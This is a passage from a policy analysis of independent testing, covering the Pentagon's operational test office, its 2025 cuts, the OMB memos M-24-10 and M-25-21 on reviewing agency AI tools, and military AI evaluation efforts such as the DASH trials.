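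Audits can therefore make self-certification more reliable, but only if the auditors are separate from the company. An audit would change little if a contractor could choose its auditor or, as MORSECORP did, keep the report private. Random checks apply structural separation to a sample of cases. For the claims office, the agency could let the head run her own trial but have its audit division repeat one trial in five. The auditors would draw the files at random and send the results directly to the agency's leadership. This would suit a tool whose errors staff can find and correct within days, but a tool that can cause irreversible harm needs an outside check before anyone uses it.

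## The record of independent weapons testing

Major American weapons have had an outside check of this kind since 1983, when Congress created the Pentagon's office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress, not to the officials who develop and buy weapons.

The Pentagon tests weapons in two main ways. Contractors, laboratories and military organisations carry out developmental testing while engineers are still working on a system, to check whether it meets its specification. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the system in realistic conditions to see whether it does its job. A radio could have the specified range and still fail operational testing because soldiers can't work it with gloves on.

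### Why Congress created the office

Congress acted after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed embarrassingly in tests, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog POGO. In 1983, GAO also questioned the services' joint tests because the conditions were unrealistic and the analysis was poor. GAO thought part of the problem might be that the Pentagon's director of research and engineering oversaw the test programme.

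People often link the office with the Bradley, an armoured vehicle that carries infantry into battle. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) lists early problems with the Bradley among the reasons for creating the office. The vehicle was far along in development before it had a full test programme, and it missed its targets for weight, use in water and the number of soldiers it could carry. The best-known dispute came later, when the Army fired weapons at Bradleys to test how well they would survive.

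GAO's *Concerns About the Army's Vulnerability Testing* reports that the Army's results did not give a realistic picture because the Army had gathered too little information, left out expected casualties and set conditions that made the vehicle look less vulnerable. Colonel James Burton, who monitored the tests for the Pentagon, told Congress that the Army had picked the exact spots it wanted to hit (Stars and Stripes, 1986). The Los Angeles Times opinion article *We're Being Shortchanged on New Army Vehicle* cites a GAO finding that the Army avoided shots that could have directly hit the stored ammunition. Choosing where to aim had much the same effect as choosing clean files to test the claims office's tool.

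The Army replied that unqualified people were misreading the data and that the Bradley was not designed to stop anti-tank rounds. The second point may be a fair defence of the design, but commanders still needed to know what would happen to the soldiers inside if one hit.

The Army suspended a second phase of Bradley tests in 1986 because of a disagreement with the Pentagon, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986). It kept buying the vehicles in the meantime. GAO expected the Army to have 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys before the tests ended in 1988, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. Congress added live-fire testing to the law in 1986. The Army's later changes to the vehicle included extra armour, liners to protect the crew from flying debris, and new ways of storing fuel and ammunition, according to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990).

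### Who holds each role

The military services run most of the tests that the test office oversees. According to GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015), each service has its own operational test agency, which represents the troops who will use a weapon and is separate from the programme that develops it. The agency plans the tests and can run them only after the test office approves the plans. The test office then monitors the tests.

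Before the Pentagon decides on full production of a weapon, the test office must report to the Secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable. A weapon is effective if it accomplishes its mission when ordinary troops use it, and suitable if it is reliable, safe and practical enough to put into service.

| Role | Who holds it | Separate from the service that wants the weapon? |
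|---|---|---|
| Setting the pass mark | The services and a joint military council approve the requirements | Partly: the test office can judge the weapon by its mission instead |
| Choosing and paying the evaluator | The service uses its own test agency, and the weapons programme bears most of the cost | No |
| Running the test | The service's test agency, under a plan the test office approves | Partly |
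| Controlling access | The service supplies the weapons and troops, and the test office monitors | Partly |
| Controlling publication | The test office reports to the Secretary and Congress | Yes |
| Deciding on use | Leaders of the service or the Pentagon | No |

The law requires a report from the office before a weapon can go into full production, but the report doesn't have to be favourable. CBS News therefore overstated the office's power when it said, in a 2025 article about cuts to the office, that no weapon can go into full production without its "signoff". The office's influence depends largely on who reads the report. William LaPlante, who was in charge of buying weapons under President Biden, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office was "the hammer" that made the services test thoroughly, because Congress and the press paid attention to its findings. His praise carries some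 weight because the office was scrutinising programmes he was responsible for.

The new office had a legal right to report independently, but it made little difference at first because it knew too little about the tests. According to GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987), it watched only a limited number of them and was not fully aware of conditions that influenced their results. In *Weapons Testing* (1988), which covers six weapons, GAO reported that the office had some effect on testing but a minimal one on major production decisions. In the full version of that report, *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting*, GAO warned that weapons still tended to look better in tests than they were likely to be in combat.

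### Faults found after developmental testing

By 2015 the office was reporting many more faults. DOT&E's *Problem Discovery Affecting OT&E* covers 75 operational tests of 66 programmes in fiscal 2015. In 48 of the tests (64%), the weapon had problems serious enough to harm the office's verdict on it. In 29 (39%), at least one serious problem had been unknown before operational testing began.

Some of these faults were hard to find without realistic tests. Crews of the CH-53E helicopter could clear faults in a missile-warning and defence system by restarting it. The manual gave the time for each step, but only a realistic test showed that the whole sequence could leave the crew at risk for a long time during a mission. Of the 20 new problems with suitability, seven involved poor reliability and seven involved training or manuals. All five new problems with survivability were cybersecurity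 weaknesses.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the testers having no stake in the result on the number of faults they found. Operational tests use different people and conditions, much as the agency's auditors used old scans as well as clean files. The office also has an interest in showing that its work is useful, and it decided which problems counted as serious.

Faults known before operational testing may be better evidence about incentives. Three quarters of the problems with effectiveness were known by then, and many programmes had gone ahead because they planned to deal with them later. In one case, contractors had already seen faults in a system that defends ships against missiles, but the Navy did not make repairs a high priority until operational tests showed that the ship could miss incoming cruise missiles.

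The office also checked what had happened to 33 programmes whose problems it had reported a year earlier:

| Status in fiscal 2015 | Programmes |
|---|---|
| All repairs made and confirmed in operational testing | 3 |
| Some or all repairs made, but new or known problems appeared in testing | 20 |
| Some repairs possibly made, with more testing under way or planned | 6 |
| No repairs planned, or no plan to test them within two years | 4 |

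At least 23 of the 33 programmes had therefore made some repairs. Some would probably have done so without the report, since many of the problems were already known. The low number of complete repairs suggests that publishing a fault puts pressure on a programme to fix it but does not guarantee a repair.

### Disputes that changed a test or a weapon

The office's influence is easier to see when it disagreed with a service, because the service's original plan shows what would probably have happened otherwise. GAO examined ten of the most serious disputes from fiscal 2010 to 2014 and found that the office had valid concerns in all ten.

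In one dispute over sample size, the Army wanted to test a vehicle that lays bridges for tanks by having it put down and pick up its bridge 36 times. The test office calculated that the trial needed at least 65 cycles, and the Army eventually planned 66. If a machine fails with probability *p* each time, its probability of completing *n* cycles without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After 36 failure-free cycles, the Army could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below 8%. After 66 failure-free cycles, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below 4.4%. The office and the Army's own test command also had the trial moved to Fort Hood because the original site was not realistic enough.

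Another dispute was about whether the test sample matched the product. The Marine Corps planned to test a radar with one kind of semiconductor, although 80% of the radars it expected to buy would contain a newer kind. The test office insisted on testing the newer kind, and the programme changed its plan. The office had also criticised the radar's reliability targets, and later a panel commissioned by the Navy found similar faults with them. This supports the office's judgement, because the panel was working for the service on the other side of the dispute.

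In 2011 the test office pointed out that the Paladin, a self-propelled gun, would not protect its crew against some of the threats it was supposed to face, even if it met its specification. The Army responded by rewriting the requirements so that the Paladin would travel only on routes already cleared of most roadside bombs. The office argued that recent combat experience showed this was not good enough. The Pentagon's head of acquisition then ordered the Army to design and test armour for the underside, at an estimated cost of $1.6 million for five kits.

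The office does not always ask for more testing. Some service officials told GAO that resolving a dispute had reduced the operational testing they had to do. In another case, two military commands asked the office to oversee a fingerprint database after several failed attempts to deploy an upgrade. Programme officials said the office's involvement helped them get the upgrade tested and deployed on time. But GAO chose serious disputes, so these ten cases cannot show how often the office improves an ordinary test.

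A bad test result doesn't necessarily keep a weapon out of use. The Patriot air defence system failed to meet all its key requirements in operational tests in 2002, according to DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014). The Army delayed the decision on full production by at least 15 years but kept buying missiles in two-year batches. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The Army later changed the software to address problems from both the tests and the war.

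### What operational testing costs

Service officials told GAO that 42 of the 454 programmes under oversight between fiscal 2010 and 2014, or about 9%, had a significant dispute with the test office. During the same period the office approved 620 test plans and rejected 14 test documents, some of which it approved after changes. Most of the ten disputes that GAO studied had limited effects on cost and schedule. Three were more expensive or disruptive:

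- A destroyer's defences: the office wanted to fire missiles at an unmanned ship carrying the new radar and combat system, at an extra cost of $320 million to $470 million. It estimated that the Navy could recover about $230 million by reusing the equipment.
- The F-35 fighter: the Pentagon provided $491 million to improve its facilities for testing aircraft against modern air defences. The money came from outside the F-35 budget, and other aircraft could use the facilities too.
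- The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford*: setting off explosives near the ship to test its resistance to shock could delay its deployment by one to six months. Waiting for the next carrier would delay the test by five to seven years.

A smaller dispute involved a new combat helmet, which arrived about 12 months late and cost $2 million more than planned. Marine Corps officials partly blamed the office's test rules, but the helmet had also failed a small-arms test after a change in manufacturing. The delay kept a weaker helmet from reaching troops, so it would be misleading to count all of it as a drawback of testing.

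GAO's figures probably leave out some costs. A programme might agree to an unnecessary test because it expects to lose a dispute, and that test would not appear among the 42 disputes. Officials also complained that approval took too long and that senior staff sometimes rejected plans their juniors had accepted. However, an independent assessment for the Pentagon in 2011 found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, costs or delays.

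The test office looked at 78 programmes in 2011 and estimated that operational testing added about 1% to the average programme's total cost. Suppose a programme has one operational test, with a 39% chance of finding a serious new problem, the rate recorded in fiscal 2015. The test would pay for itself if finding such a problem early saved more than about 2.6% of the programme's cost (1% ÷ 0.39). This calculation leaves out the cost of any delay and the value of soldiers' lives. But programmes pay for the test late in development, when they often have little money left, so a manager can struggle to afford it even when it is a good investment.

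DOT&E has also studied why programmes run late, which amounts to a first-party evaluation of its own effect on schedules. It examined 115 programmes with delays, nearly all of six months or more, and most had several causes:

| Cause of delay | Programmes affected |
|---|---|
| Faults found in developmental or operational testing | 87 |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 |
| Manufacturing, software or integration | 61 |
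| Problems in carrying out the tests, such as a lack of ships or targets | 26 |

The office concluded that faults in weapons cause delays and that testing itself rarely does. In 17 of the 87 programmes, the faults appeared only in operational testing. Critics could object that the office decided what counted as a fault and how to classify each delay. Still, every programme that had trouble carrying out its tests also had at least one other cause of delay.

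### Late tests and fast-changing software

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, makes a different criticism in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024), that the Pentagon tests too late. It found that years can pass between setting a weapon's requirements and testing it in realistic conditions, while enemy weapons improve. A weapon may then meet every requirement and still fail the operational test, because the testers use newer threats.

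The problem is worse for software. The board found that testing at fixed milestones was hindering a faster process the Pentagon had designed for software, and that no weapons programme was using that process. It recommended automated testing throughout development, with testers involved from the start. A single large test before release would cause the same difficulty for an AI tool that changes every few months. In December 2025, GAO also recommended involving testers earlier, and the Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations.

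Despite these criticisms, the board advised keeping the test office separate. It considered putting developmental and operational testing under one new director, or moving operational testing to the under secretary for research and engineering. The second option would have resembled the arrangement that GAO had partly blamed for poor tests in 1983. The board thought neither change was likely to speed up testing and both would cause new problems. Staff from both Pentagon testing oversight offices advised its task force, so the board may have heard more from people who favoured the existing structure.

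Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who had also run Pentagon acquisition, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office added value but was burdensome, and that scaling back its expanded role might make sense.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end all contractor support within seven days. In the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The office cost about $377 million a year, according to CBS News.

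GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's testing office had 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the original staff differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives 126 posts, of which 106 were filled, while Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 82 civilians and 12 military staff. By January 2026 the cyber team had nine of its ten posts back, but the land warfare team had only five of 19.

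The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. In some cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and a shortage of staff could have influenced that decision.

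Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts (265/89) to 5.8 at the lowest point (173/30), then fell to 3.8 after the partial recovery (173/45). These ratios include administrative posts but leave out contractors. Air & Space Forces Magazine put the number of contract staff at between 100 and 200, so the real loss of capacity was probably larger.

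The office's remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to assess, including some outside their expertise. They also had less space secure enough for classified work, and lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor managed it. They warned that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. The staff had a reason to emphasise the harm, because their colleagues had just lost their jobs, but they were also best placed to know which tests nobody was monitoring.

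Some weapons may be developed without the office's oversight. Military Times reported that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 projects in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast-track process. Staff feared that the services could use this process to avoid tests that the law requires for major programmes. GAO identified a greater risk, but no confirmed case of a weapon reaching troops with a fault the office had missed.

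In November 2025, Hegseth defended taking more risk in buying weapons, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He argues that troops are also in danger while they wait for better equipment. That is reasonable where existing equipment is poor and a new weapon probably works, but operational testing is one of the main ways to find out whether it does. The office was already smaller when the Pentagon issued its military AI strategy in 2026.

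### What fewer reported faults would mean

The shorter oversight list could by itself reduce the number of faults in the office's future reports. If the number of tests fell in proportion to the list and the rate of serious problems stayed at 64%, the number of tests with serious problems would fall from 48 in fiscal 2015 to about 31.

A fall in the rate would also be ambiguous, because weapons may have improved or testers may be missing more faults. If 80% of weapons have a serious fault and testers find it 80% of the time, they will report faults in 64% of weapons (0.8 × 0.8). The reported rate would fall to 48% if only 60% of weapons had a serious fault and testers still found 80% of the faults. It would also fall to 48% if 80% of weapons still had a serious fault but overstretched testers found only 60% of the faults. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at the office, described the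 second possibility to Air & Space Forces Magazine as "No testers, no failures".

The programmes that lost oversight were not chosen at random, so comparing them with those still on the list would not show whether weaker testing explains any fall in reported faults. Programmes that have finished testing should have fewer new faults to report anyway, and the Pentagon was also changing how it buys weapons at about the same time. Faults that appear after weapons enter service would be more informative, but they may take years to emerge. It would be faster to copy Gujarat's back-checks by having a fully staffed outside team repeat a random sample of tests. If that team found many faults that the first testers had missed, weaker testing would be the more likely explanation for the fall.

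DOT&E says in *Test and Evaluation Resources* that it plans to study the effects of recent cuts in the Pentagon's testing workforce. Outsiders may find it harder to do the same. In a letter to Hegseth, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) and other members of Congress complained that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July 2026. Those reports contain the fault counts needed to compare testing before and after the cuts.

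## Government AI tools since 2025: who tests and who signs

Civilian agencies review their own AI tools, whereas the Pentagon's test office is separate from the officials who want a weapon. An April 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the civilian agencies' rules on who tests a tool and who approves it. The military follows different policies, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and President Trump rewrote in 2026 to speed up AI adoption.

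### From the test to the signature

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, told civilian agencies to adopt AI faster but kept some minimum safeguards for uses he called high-impact. Russell Vought is OMB's director, and people usually call his memo M-25-21. A use is high-impact if the tool's output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to things such as benefits, housing and credit. Before deploying such a tool, an agency has to take four steps:

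1. Test the tool in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and plan how to reduce its risks.
2. Write an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs and the dates for reassessing it.
3. Have a reviewer within the agency read the assessment and point out concerns or gaps.
4. Pass the reviewer's comments to the person who accepts the risk, who then signs.

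The reviewer must be someone "who has not been involved in the development". This rule excludes the people who built the tool, but not the unit that wants to use it. When an agency buys a finished product, the rule excludes almost no one at the agency, because the vendor's staff did the development. Such purchases are probably common, since contractors had a part in 72% of the deployed federal uses whose origins agencies disclosed, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

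Vought also encourages agencies to have mission owners, the officials "accountable for the mission outcome", accept risk at the lowest appropriate level. The head of the claims office could therefore sign for her own tool after one of her caseworkers had reviewed the paperwork. If the assessment gave only the 91% overall agreement, the caseworker would have to think to ask about urgent files, and then raise the problem with the boss.

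The case for this arrangement is reasonable. An official who has to answer for a failure has some reason to avoid one, and she knows the work better than a distant committee does. Vought wants risk decisions made quickly, and technologists who spoke to Brookings described a risk-averse culture that holds back useful tools. But the incentive works only if the person who signed bears the consequences of a failure, and at the claims office those would fall mainly on claimants.

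The memo lets each agency decide how well a tool must perform, but the agency must have a plan to stop using a tool that does not perform "at an appropriate level". An agency that can't see a tool's code or data may query the tool and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor, which runs the test and returns the results. Vought separately advises agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their tools on the test data, which is harder to do once a vendor has that data.

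### What the 2024 rules asked of the reviewer

M-25-21 replaced a memo that Shalanda Young (2024), OMB's director under President Biden, had issued under the title *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier memo, known as M-24-10, also kept the review inside the agency, but gave the reviewer more to do.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
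|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The chief AI officer, an AI oversight board or another office that already does testing | A reviewer within the agency |
| Who may not review | Anyone "directly involved in the system's development" | Anyone "involved in the development" |
| What the reviewer reads | At least the impact assessment and the results of real-world testing | The impact assessment |
| What the reviewer must do | Ensure that the tool works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks | Identify "potential concerns or gaps" |
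| Where the review goes | Into a release process, such as the security approval | To the person accepting the risk |
| Later reviews | At least once a year, with an internal authority not directly involved in development or operation | Periodic human review where feasible, with no rule on who does it |

The 2025 wording is stricter in one respect, because it drops the word "directly", but otherwise it gives the reviewer less power. Under the 2024 rules, a review office that thought a tool's risks outweighed its benefits could not honestly pass it. Now a reviewer can state that objection in a comment, and the mission owner can read it and sign anyway. Access to the test results also matters, because the claims office's results might have shown the nine misplaced urgent files even if the impact assessment did not.

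Neither memo bars the unit that will use the tool from reviewing it before deployment. Young's yearly review came closest, since it required an authority outside both the tool's operation and its development. Neither memo requires the reviewer to repeat the test. If an office tested the tool on clean digital files and left out old scans, a reviewer who read only the paperwork might never find out.

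Few agencies had to apply the stronger wording, so there is little evidence on whether it produced better reviews. By December 2024, agencies had identified 227 uses that affected people's rights or safety. OMB had given 206 of them (91%) up to a year's extra time, according to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. Independent evaluation was one of the requirements agencies most often asked to postpone. Vought replaced the memo in April 2025, before the extra year had ended, and set a new deadline of 3 April 2026. The delays show that agencies found independent review difficult under both administrations.

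### Deciding that the safeguards don't apply

An agency can avoid all four steps by deciding that a use is not high-impact. Vought lists purposes that agencies should presume to be high-impact, such as deciding on benefits, diagnosing patients and identifying criminal suspects. Under the 2024 rules, only the agency's chief AI officer could set the presumption aside, after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now an official, who may work in the programme that wants the tool, can set it aside by sending written reasons to the chief AI officer, who may reverse the decision and must show it to OMB on request.

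FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed 110 uses in 2025 as presumed high-impact but not actually so, about one for every four they labeled high-impact. Many explained that the tool was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's policy, said it could serve as a loophole, because AI usually informs a human decision and it is hard to tell how much weight the human gives it.

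The phrase was already in Young's memo, so the problem did not begin with Vought. It would still help the head of the claims office, who could argue that caseworkers decide all claims and the tool only sorts them into trays.

To check whether agencies were downgrading their tools, Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 were labelled high-impact in 2025. Nine of the other 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight uses that had not been flagged in 2024 gained the label. Agencies therefore kept most of their risky tools under the rules, at least among those whose names stayed the same.

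Pilots are also exempt if they are small and short and the chief AI officer certifies them. The claims office's trial might qualify if it ran on live cases, but the head would need a full assessment before extending the tool to every claim.

The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard for a particular tool if the officer finds in writing that it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. These conditions are useful, but chief AI officers have their own stake. Vought asks them to champion their agency's AI goals while overseeing its compliance, and Young also asked them to advocate the benefits of AI.

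### What agencies reported about their reviews

OMB's inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 AI uses at civilian agencies, of which 445 are high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register rebuilt from OMB's own data file, sorts the agencies' answers on independent review as follows:

| Independent review | High-impact uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 37 | 8.3% |
| In progress | 90 | 20.2% |
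| Not stated | 318 | 71.5% |

The totals match other accounts of the same data. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) also gives 3,611 uses, and Brookings counts 445 as high-impact. The split of the 445 into 37, 90 and 318 has less support, because agencies answered in their own words and AI Analytics had to decide which answers meant the same thing.

A blank field does not prove that no review took place, and it may be within the rules. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* required an answer only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so agencies could leave the field empty for pilots and tools still in development.

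The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) probably accounts for most of the blanks. It listed 215 high-impact uses, and its first inventory for 2025 seems to have had no fields for the safeguards, because it added those fields in April 2026. By then it had 90 high-impact uses deployed, after moving four others out. If all 215 were blank in OMB's file, about 121 needed no answer, and the VA later filled in the fields for 90 more. That would leave about 103 blanks at other agencies.

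Even so, Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses. An agency that had finished its reviews would have had good reason to report them, so some of these omissions probably mean that the reviews were unfinished.

The 37 completed reviews are hard to interpret as well. Agencies were describing their own work, and the inventory records whether a review took place but not what the reviewer found or whether anyone changed the tool as a result. It also would not distinguish a review by the mission owner's deputy from one by a separate test office.

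### The deadline of April 2026

Agencies had to put the safeguards in place by 3 April 2026 or stop using the tools. FedScoop asked 28 of them what they had done, and FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very uneven results:

| Agency | What changed by mid-April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed uses, and moved four others back to development or retired them |
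| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, while its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |

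The VA's update is the largest improvement in the record, though a field can count as completed even if the entry is only that a review is still in progress. NASA's case is a small example of why the inventory is useful, because it let a reporter see that the agency's spokesperson had contradicted its published data.

After the Department of Energy changed the label on its two Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, they no longer needed an independent review. The change may have been correct, because a general office assistant is seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But the department made it around the deadline and did not answer FedScoop's questions, so outsiders can't tell whether it had reassessed the risk or only changed the label.

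The Department of Energy also had one of the few waivers. Its chief AI officer waived the independent review for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, which would have made the waiver unnecessary. So far, agencies have avoided the review mainly by relabelling tools or leaving fields blank, and rarely through the formal waiver, the only one of these routes that requires a written risk assessment.

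The Justice and Homeland Security departments had not published updates when FedScoop reported. Together they had 169 high-impact uses, or 38% of the total, including face recognition for law enforcement. A partial government shutdown had been disrupting Homeland Security for more than 50 days. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* that the Justice Department's inventory made it very hard to tell who was auditing or stress-testing its tools.

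At least a few agencies paused, retired or withdrew tools because of the deadline. Publication and the threat of having to stop using a tool influenced these decisions more than the reviewers' independence did. No agency told FedScoop that an independent reviewer had found a fault.

Agencies are also poor at sharing what they learn from testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 purchases at four agencies, including the VA and the Pentagon, and found that none of the four systematically collected lessons, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract. All four agreed to start doing so. Until they do, each mission owner who buys a tool has to work out from scratch what to require of a vendor that may have sold it many times.

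### Testing as a "blocker" in the military

M-25-21 does not apply to AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon does not have to list its individual uses of AI in the inventory. The public therefore has no count of military reviews to compare with the civilian count.

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered the Department of War to become an "AI-first" force. His strategy (Department of War, 2026) lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with security approvals, contracting and hiring rules. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. The board can't cancel the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But a command that buys an AI tool as ordinary software may be subject only to the department's own testing rules, which the board can waive.

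The board answers to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also receives monthly progress reports on seven leading AI projects. An under secretary who hears that a test is delaying one of these projects can therefore have the board waive it. GAO had doubts about a similar arrangement for weapons tests in 1983. A civilian chief AI officer who waives a safeguard must assess the risk in writing and publish a summary. The unclassified strategy sets no such conditions for the board.

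The strategy also requires the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs much of the department's AI work, to measure how quickly the seven projects deploy and update their tools, and to rank a wider group of projects by speed and impact. The office must get new commercial models to troops within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to do this becomes a primary criterion for buying a model. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a tool and how it affects the mission.

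A tool's effect on the mission could be a demanding measure if someone without a stake collected the data. Usage is a weaker measure, because staff may use a tool heavily when told to, whether or not it works. The same office has to speed up adoption and define the measures of success, so it has a conflict of interest much like that of the head of the claims office, who chose her own pass mark.

Vendors also lose some influence, because future contracts must allow "any lawful use" of a model, so a developer can't forbid uses it considers unsafe. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States, and the Pentagon retaliated in February and March 2026. A vendor's assurance that its own product is ready is weak evidence, because the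 vendor has a commercial interest in saying so. A buyer should take the vendor more seriously when it risks a large contract by warning that the product is not ready for some purpose.

### The argument for speed

Hegseth argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In a speech reported in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would treat barriers such as testing as operational risks. Emil Michael, the under secretary whose office has the board, made the same case in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, saying the department had to keep pace with the AI industry.

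This argument is stronger for AI than for tanks. If a better model replaces the current one after six months, a two-month test takes up a third of that time. For a tank that stays in service for 20 years, the same test takes up less than 1%.

The test is still worthwhile if a bad tool could do enough harm to outweigh the delay. Suppose one tool in ten has a serious fault, and two months of testing always finds it. Testing all ten loses a third of the benefit from the nine good tools, which equals the full benefit of three. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if a bad tool does more than three times as much harm as a good one does good. A tool that drafts memos is unlikely to do that much harm, but one that helps to choose targets could. The strategy sets the same pace for both kinds. Its seven projects range from office assistants to AI agents for battle management, including the "kill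 chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

Hegseth's answer is to test through use, by giving tools to troops, collecting feedback within days and sending out corrections quickly. That should catch faults that users can see, possibly sooner than a formal test would. It won't catch a fault that appears only when an enemy jams the network or feeds the tool false data, because peacetime users never meet those conditions. Critics also object that a testing rule is much weaker once programmes can ask a board to lift it, and the programmes with the most to lose from a test have the strongest reason to ask.

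Past results don't settle the dispute. Weapons testers found serious new problems in 39% of operational tests in fiscal 2015, far more than the 10% assumed here. At that rate, testing would be worth the delay if the harm from a bad tool were at least about half the benefit from a good one (0.61 ÷ 3 ÷ 0.39). But those tests mostly covered complicated machines, and nobody has published a comparable rate for military AI software.

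### The Air Force's DASH trials

The Air Force's DASH trials show how a military sponsor can keep most of the roles in an AI test. The software being tested suggests how to respond to a threat, for example by matching aircraft to targets, and the trials compare the results with those of officers working without it. The team responsible for modernising the Air Force's battle management sponsors the trials and runs them with an Air Force unit in Nevada. Companies and military programmers supply the software.

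After the second trial, in 2025, the Air Force announced that the software had produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as people had. Major General Robert Claude, who worked with the sponsoring team, was more careful that September, saying that not all of the machine's plans were completely viable.

After the third trial, the Air Force reported that 97% of the best tool's solutions were viable, compared with 48% of the options that people came up with, and that people took about 19 minutes. This comparison favours the tools because it sets the best of several against human plans overall. If six tools each produce a viable plan 90% of the time, and each gets 20 problems, any one tool has a 12% chance of a perfect score (0.9²⁰), but the chance that at least one of the six gets a perfect score is 54%.

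Picking the best tool can't explain the whole gap between 48% and 97%, so the software probably helped with these problems, but how much it would help with others is less clear. The sponsor chose the task, ran the trial and announced the figures, and it had a stake in the result. A unit outside the sponsoring team could have written new problems and had officers grade the plans without knowing which came from a machine.

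This matters little for an early experiment, because the sponsor mainly wants to learn what to build next, and Claude's remark suggests that the team was learning. It would matter more if the Air Force used the 97% to justify buying the software. Under the January strategy, a successful demonstration by a project's own leaders and users counts as progress, so officials could base a funding decision on an experimental figure like this without anyone repeating the test.

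### A shared system for testing vendors' models

In March 2026, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies began looking for a common way to test AI models from different vendors. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, had asked companies to propose an "evaluation harness" under the name Mystic Depot. The harness would connect to a model, run a set of tests and score the results.

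The Pentagon's requirements for an AI testing system address several weaknesses of vendors' own tests. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) reports that the system must reproducibly simulate battlefield stress and failing networks, and run automated attacks to check whether an enemy could hijack or confuse the models. It must also help determine which abilities matter for a mission and what counts as a good score, and must not favour any vendor. Companies had less than two weeks to respond.

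Such a system could remove much of the conflict between testing and speed. If the tests ran automatically, the department could test a new model within the 30 days the strategy allows and rerun the same tests after every update.

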